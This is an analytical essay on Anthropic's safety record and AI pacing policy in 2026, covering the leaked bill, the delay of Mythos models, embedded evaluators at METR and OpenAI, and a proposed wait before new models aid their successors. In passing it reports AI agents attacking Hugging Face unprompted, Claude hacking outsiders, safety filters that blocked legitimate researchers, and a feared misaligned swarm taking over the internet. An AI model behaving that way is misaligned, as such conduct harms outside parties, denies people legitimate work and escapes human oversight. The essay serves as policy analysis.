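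Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, noted that Anthropic had long justified being at the frontier partly because it gave the company a place in policy debates. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated leaked, and Hashim thought it showed that business interests had won out over safety. Anthropic replied that the draft was open to improvement.

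### Calvin's nine items

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak had put Anthropic on the defensive. Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode AI, thought the company's explanation avoided the main issue. On October 19, he listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Two days later, Amodei replied with a list of nine sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety.

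Four of Calvin's items concern speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips and signed deals for $500 billion in computing power. Claude now "led" 26% of its AI development tasks, and the company was spending heavily on computing to accelerate its research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei called all this ordinary business and said that it came before his September call for the industry to slow down. The chip plan, at least, did come first, since SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) appeared in August. But the critics' complaint is that ordinary business at the frontier speeds up the race, and Amodei's point about timing does not address that.

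Amodei defended both version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP and the company's separate compliance framework, which Calvin said put no binding limits on models the company uses internally.

He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better, and he took responsibility. One was the draft bill. Another was a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The third was a comment, made after an accord at the White House, that "you can't do safety from second place".

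It is unclear how much Amodei meant by that last concession, because the comment bluntly states his own strategy. In the same reply, he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. He may regret the wording or timing more than the idea.

### Amodei's nine costly choices

Amodei argued that his list far outweighed Calvin's, but acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice. Mowshowitz did not think any of the choices was a scheme, but thought other legitimate considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The motives below are possibilities, and any of them could coexist with a real concern for safety.

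| Anthropic's choice | Another possible motive |
|---|---|
| Backing SB 53 and other state laws | The laws mostly required things Anthropic already did |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release | Avoiding blame for cyberattacks |
| Proposing that government be able to block models | The rule would bind rivals too |
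| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Loyalty of staff and customers |
| Supporting controls on chip exports | The controls hold back Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Making Claude harder to copy |
| Publishing long reports on its models | Customers' trust, and legal duties to disclose |
| Giving 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | Goodwill before the share sale |

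Self-interest explains the Pentagon dispute least well. Anthropic refused to give the US military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic was plainly willing to accept harm to its business for a principle, but the dispute has little to do with how fast AI advances.

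Anthropic's support for state laws is weaker evidence of sacrifice, though Amodei says it was politically risky. He has said that Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 because detailed rules written too early might miss the real risks. That position is reasonable, but it was also relatively easy to take for a company that already published its safety policy.

Anthropic's choice most relevant to the race was to delay its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin reports that Anthropic had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, Anthropic gave access only to a few partners, who used the models to defend computer systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably sacrificed a "significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

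A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), adds that the public version, Fable 5, came out on June 9 with strict safeguards, while selected partners got Mythos 5 with some restrictions lifted. Amodei gave no figure for the revenue Anthropic had lost or the harm it had prevented. The same account says the biological safeguards still frustrate legitimate researchers, because Fable 5 passes questions that trigger the filter to a weaker model. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

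The four months gave the people who defend computer systems time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tools. The head start was short, since by October Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. But Amodei described a delay in releasing the models, not in developing them. A company that withholds a strong model from customers while its own researchers keep using it gives up sales without necessarily slowing its research.

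The two lists therefore do not really offset each other. Amodei's shows that Anthropic often gives up money or political favour for safety, which is good evidence that its concern is not a pose. Calvin's first four items are about how hard Anthropic is pushing to build stronger AI, and a company can sincerely make those sacrifices while pushing hard. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, and if Congress creates a power to block models, it could slow everyone, but nothing on Amodei's list clearly slows Anthropic's own development.

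### How much faster?

Nobody appears to have published a measured estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals. The available figures are about Anthropic itself. Claude's 26% share of development tasks, for instance, does not measure how much longer those tasks would have taken without it, or how important they were.

The acceleration is hard to measure even within the company. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the research organisation METR questioned the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, since METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

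To estimate Anthropic's effect on its rivals, researchers would need to know when OpenAI or Google had internally planned to launch a model before an Anthropic release, and when the model actually launched. The hurried launch of ChatGPT is one such case, but the account of it comes from anonymous sources. Researchers could calculate the average change in launch date from several documented cases, including those where the date did not move.

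Launch dates would not be enough to show that Anthropic speeds up the race, because a company can release a finished model early without having built it any faster. Changes in training schedules, research budgets and chip orders would be better evidence, if analysts could separate Anthropic's influence from the general boom in AI. They would also have to account for how Anthropic slows its rivals by hiring AI researchers and buying chips that those companies would otherwise have had.

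## Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, 2026

By September 2026, Amodei agreed with his critics that AI was advancing too fast, but he did not agree that Anthropic should stop building it. He set out his position in three essays. In June he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. On September 12 he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. On November 30 he outlined a law and listed what Anthropic had already done on its own.

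### June: a power to block releases

Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws Anthropic had backed were no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

Amodei wanted an equivalent for AI of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified outside body would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model did badly enough, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei also wanted protections against officials using this power to play favourites.

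Anthropic's proposal of the same title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limited the rules to the largest developers. They would cover a model only if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and its developer either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The proposed power covered deploying models, not training them. A developer whose model passed the tests could start training a stronger one as soon as it liked.

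### September: slowing the gains themselves

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, which means slowing gains in capability without halting development so that safety work can keep up. Two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

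The attack did little damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic had experienced similar, milder incidents. Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

Amodei had not wanted to slow down earlier. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, but he thinks a pause then would have made little sense because researchers would have had little to study. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment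 work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

This is a reasonable account of what laboratories could have done with a pause in 2023. It is less convincing about governments, which could have used the time to hire experts and set up a testing agency. Amodei complained in June that Congress can take several years to act. Detailed rules might have missed the real risks, as he has argued, but a government can build expertise before it writes them.

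His plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company, ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

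Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step would need government support because they are legally difficult. This is presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. He wanted safety talks with China while the US kept its controls on chip exports. In November he applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

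This division of labour fits the fear of falling behind that in February led Anthropic to drop its apparent promise to pause. A company can act alone in letting evaluators in and hope that others copy it, but Amodei now looked to governments for a real slowdown.

### Embedded evaluators as a test of the race to the top

Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access is an unusually clean test of Amodei's theory, because the promise was specific, public and made on a known date, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, would do the same.

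Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18. Each company expected to invest $1 billion or more over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is a less detached judge than METR, a non-profit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

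EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides what information falls into them.

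METR soon ran into those limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster, a legitimate concern for anyone worried about a race. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

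The main finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself was responsible for much of the speedup.

OpenAI did not announce its programme until November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will study training, testing and internal use, but under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing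 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but was glad OpenAI had done it voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

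On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that it is voluntary. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

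OpenAI therefore had at least three reasons to bring in evaluators: Anthropic's example, the accord, and the embarrassment of its own agents' attack. Anthropic's example probably explains the timing and wording of Altman's pledge, since the pledge came on the same day and offered the same kind of access. It explains less about the programme OpenAI set up two months later.

The gap between the pledge and the pilot also exposes a weakness in the race to the top. Recruits and customers can easily tell whether a company has embedded evaluators, but not how much access those evaluators have. A rival can therefore get much of the credit while giving evaluators less access. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and METR has a similar right at Anthropic to disclose redactions. If other evaluators insist on the same terms, companies will find it harder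 to copy the practice in name only.

Access alone will not make the results comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods and may overlook the software around a model, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Anthropic admitted in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

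### November: what Anthropic asked for and what it did

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. He also described steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them and wrote that he hoped to formalise those steps over time.

| Proposed legal requirement | Anthropic's own practice by November 30 |
|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks of commercial models | It publishes regular risk reports |
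| Government agencies, or bodies they license, test models | It works with outside testers such as SecureBio |
| Evaluators work inside each company | METR has employee-like access |
| A much stronger model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors | It will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Government blocks training or deployment when safety lags behind capability | It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases |

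The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei pointed out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He thinks AI may be capable of this soon and that no company should allow it. The waiting period is meant to separate the two, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

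Anthropic's own version is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the new model for safety research and older models for capabilities research. Anthropic also has to decide which research the rule covers, which may be difficult because a better tool for finding bugs helps both kinds of work.

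An example shows how much waiting to use a new model for research might delay the next one. Suppose the next model requires 360 units of research, and a company completes 2 units a day with the old model's help or 3 with the new model's. If it uses the new model from the first day, it finishes in 120 days. If it waits 14 days, it completes 28 units during the wait and the remaining 332 in about 111 days, finishing roughly 5 days later. A 60-day wait would delay it by 20 days and a 90-day wait by 30.

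The wait has a much larger effect if the new model is far better at research. If it lets the company complete 60 units a day, the next model would take 6 days without a wait, nearly 20 with a 14-day wait, and 64 with a 60-day wait. The wait does little at ordinary speeds, but it keeps one generation from following another within days. This supports Amodei's description of it as a speed limit, and his claim that even a short wait stops a new model from being used immediately to build the next one.

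Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety progress by then was unsatisfactory. If nothing else changed, the next model would arrive at least six weeks later. But researchers can use existing models to keep improving its design in the meantime, so it may also turn out stronger than it would have been without the delay.

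Some of the delay's value comes from the work staff did during it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Postponing internal deployment probably slows research more directly than pausing public releases, because it withholds a tool from the researchers themselves.

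Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. That is a real sacrifice, and it partly answers the complaint that what Anthropic gives up for safety never affects its own development. But it is a single delay, while the forces that speed up research apply to every model.

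### Is the "top" high enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that runaway self-improvement would take six generations of Claude to pass beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that by 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by roughly 12 to 18 months, about the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Häggström objected that Amodei wouldn't adopt the longer wait unless competitors had to as well. He thought a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

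Häggström is among those who want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop development unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible.

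In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the race to the top itself. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad bargain if the standard at the "top" is still far too low to prevent a disaster. He also sees less need for Anthropic to lead, because Amodei admits that a company can raise standards from second place, though less powerfully.

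Nobody has measured how much influence a company loses by not leading, and Altman's quick response doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic was already at the frontier. The deeper disagreement is about how far careful work can reduce the risk. Amodei believes that the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, spreading good practices may be worth some acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If careful work still leaves a large risk, bringing every company up to Anthropic's standard would not be enough.

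### Regulatory capture and the leaked bill

Sacks attacked the plan from the other side, calling the November proposals regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. By August, Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle offices that many Americans associate with queues and paperwork. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

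Sacks has a point about costs. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. But the size thresholds in the June proposal would exempt most start-ups, and a mandatory wait would hurt most the company that had just built the strongest model, because rivals could catch up in the meantime. A market leader trying to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that rule.

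The leaked draft bill adds support to the charge. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state AI laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The draft it circulated, which leaked in October, would have overridden state laws, and critics called it weak. If they were right, the draft did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June.

Amodei's position was clearer in November, when he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also opposed letting companies escape liability for harm simply because they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz agreed with both points. A company seeking protection from its critics would probably have asked for the opposite, although "most" leaves room for dispute over which state rules would survive.

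Amodei's restraint can also be interpreted commercially. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after a record offering that raised $81 billion, and had dipped below their $83 offer price in the week before the essay. They closed at $106.45 on the day the essay appeared, up 15.9%. Investors may have liked the company's reputation for caution, decided that six weeks would do it little harm, or reacted to something else, and one day's trading is not enough to tell which.

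The Straits Times cited investor pressure as the reason for the difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 Amodei called for. Fear of losing ground to rivals would explain it equally well, and Amodei himself cites that fear in arguing for a law. But asking for a strict law carries little risk while it is unlikely to pass. The training delay is a better test of his sincerity, because in January Anthropic will have to decide, with shareholders now watching, whether its safety work is good enough to begin training.
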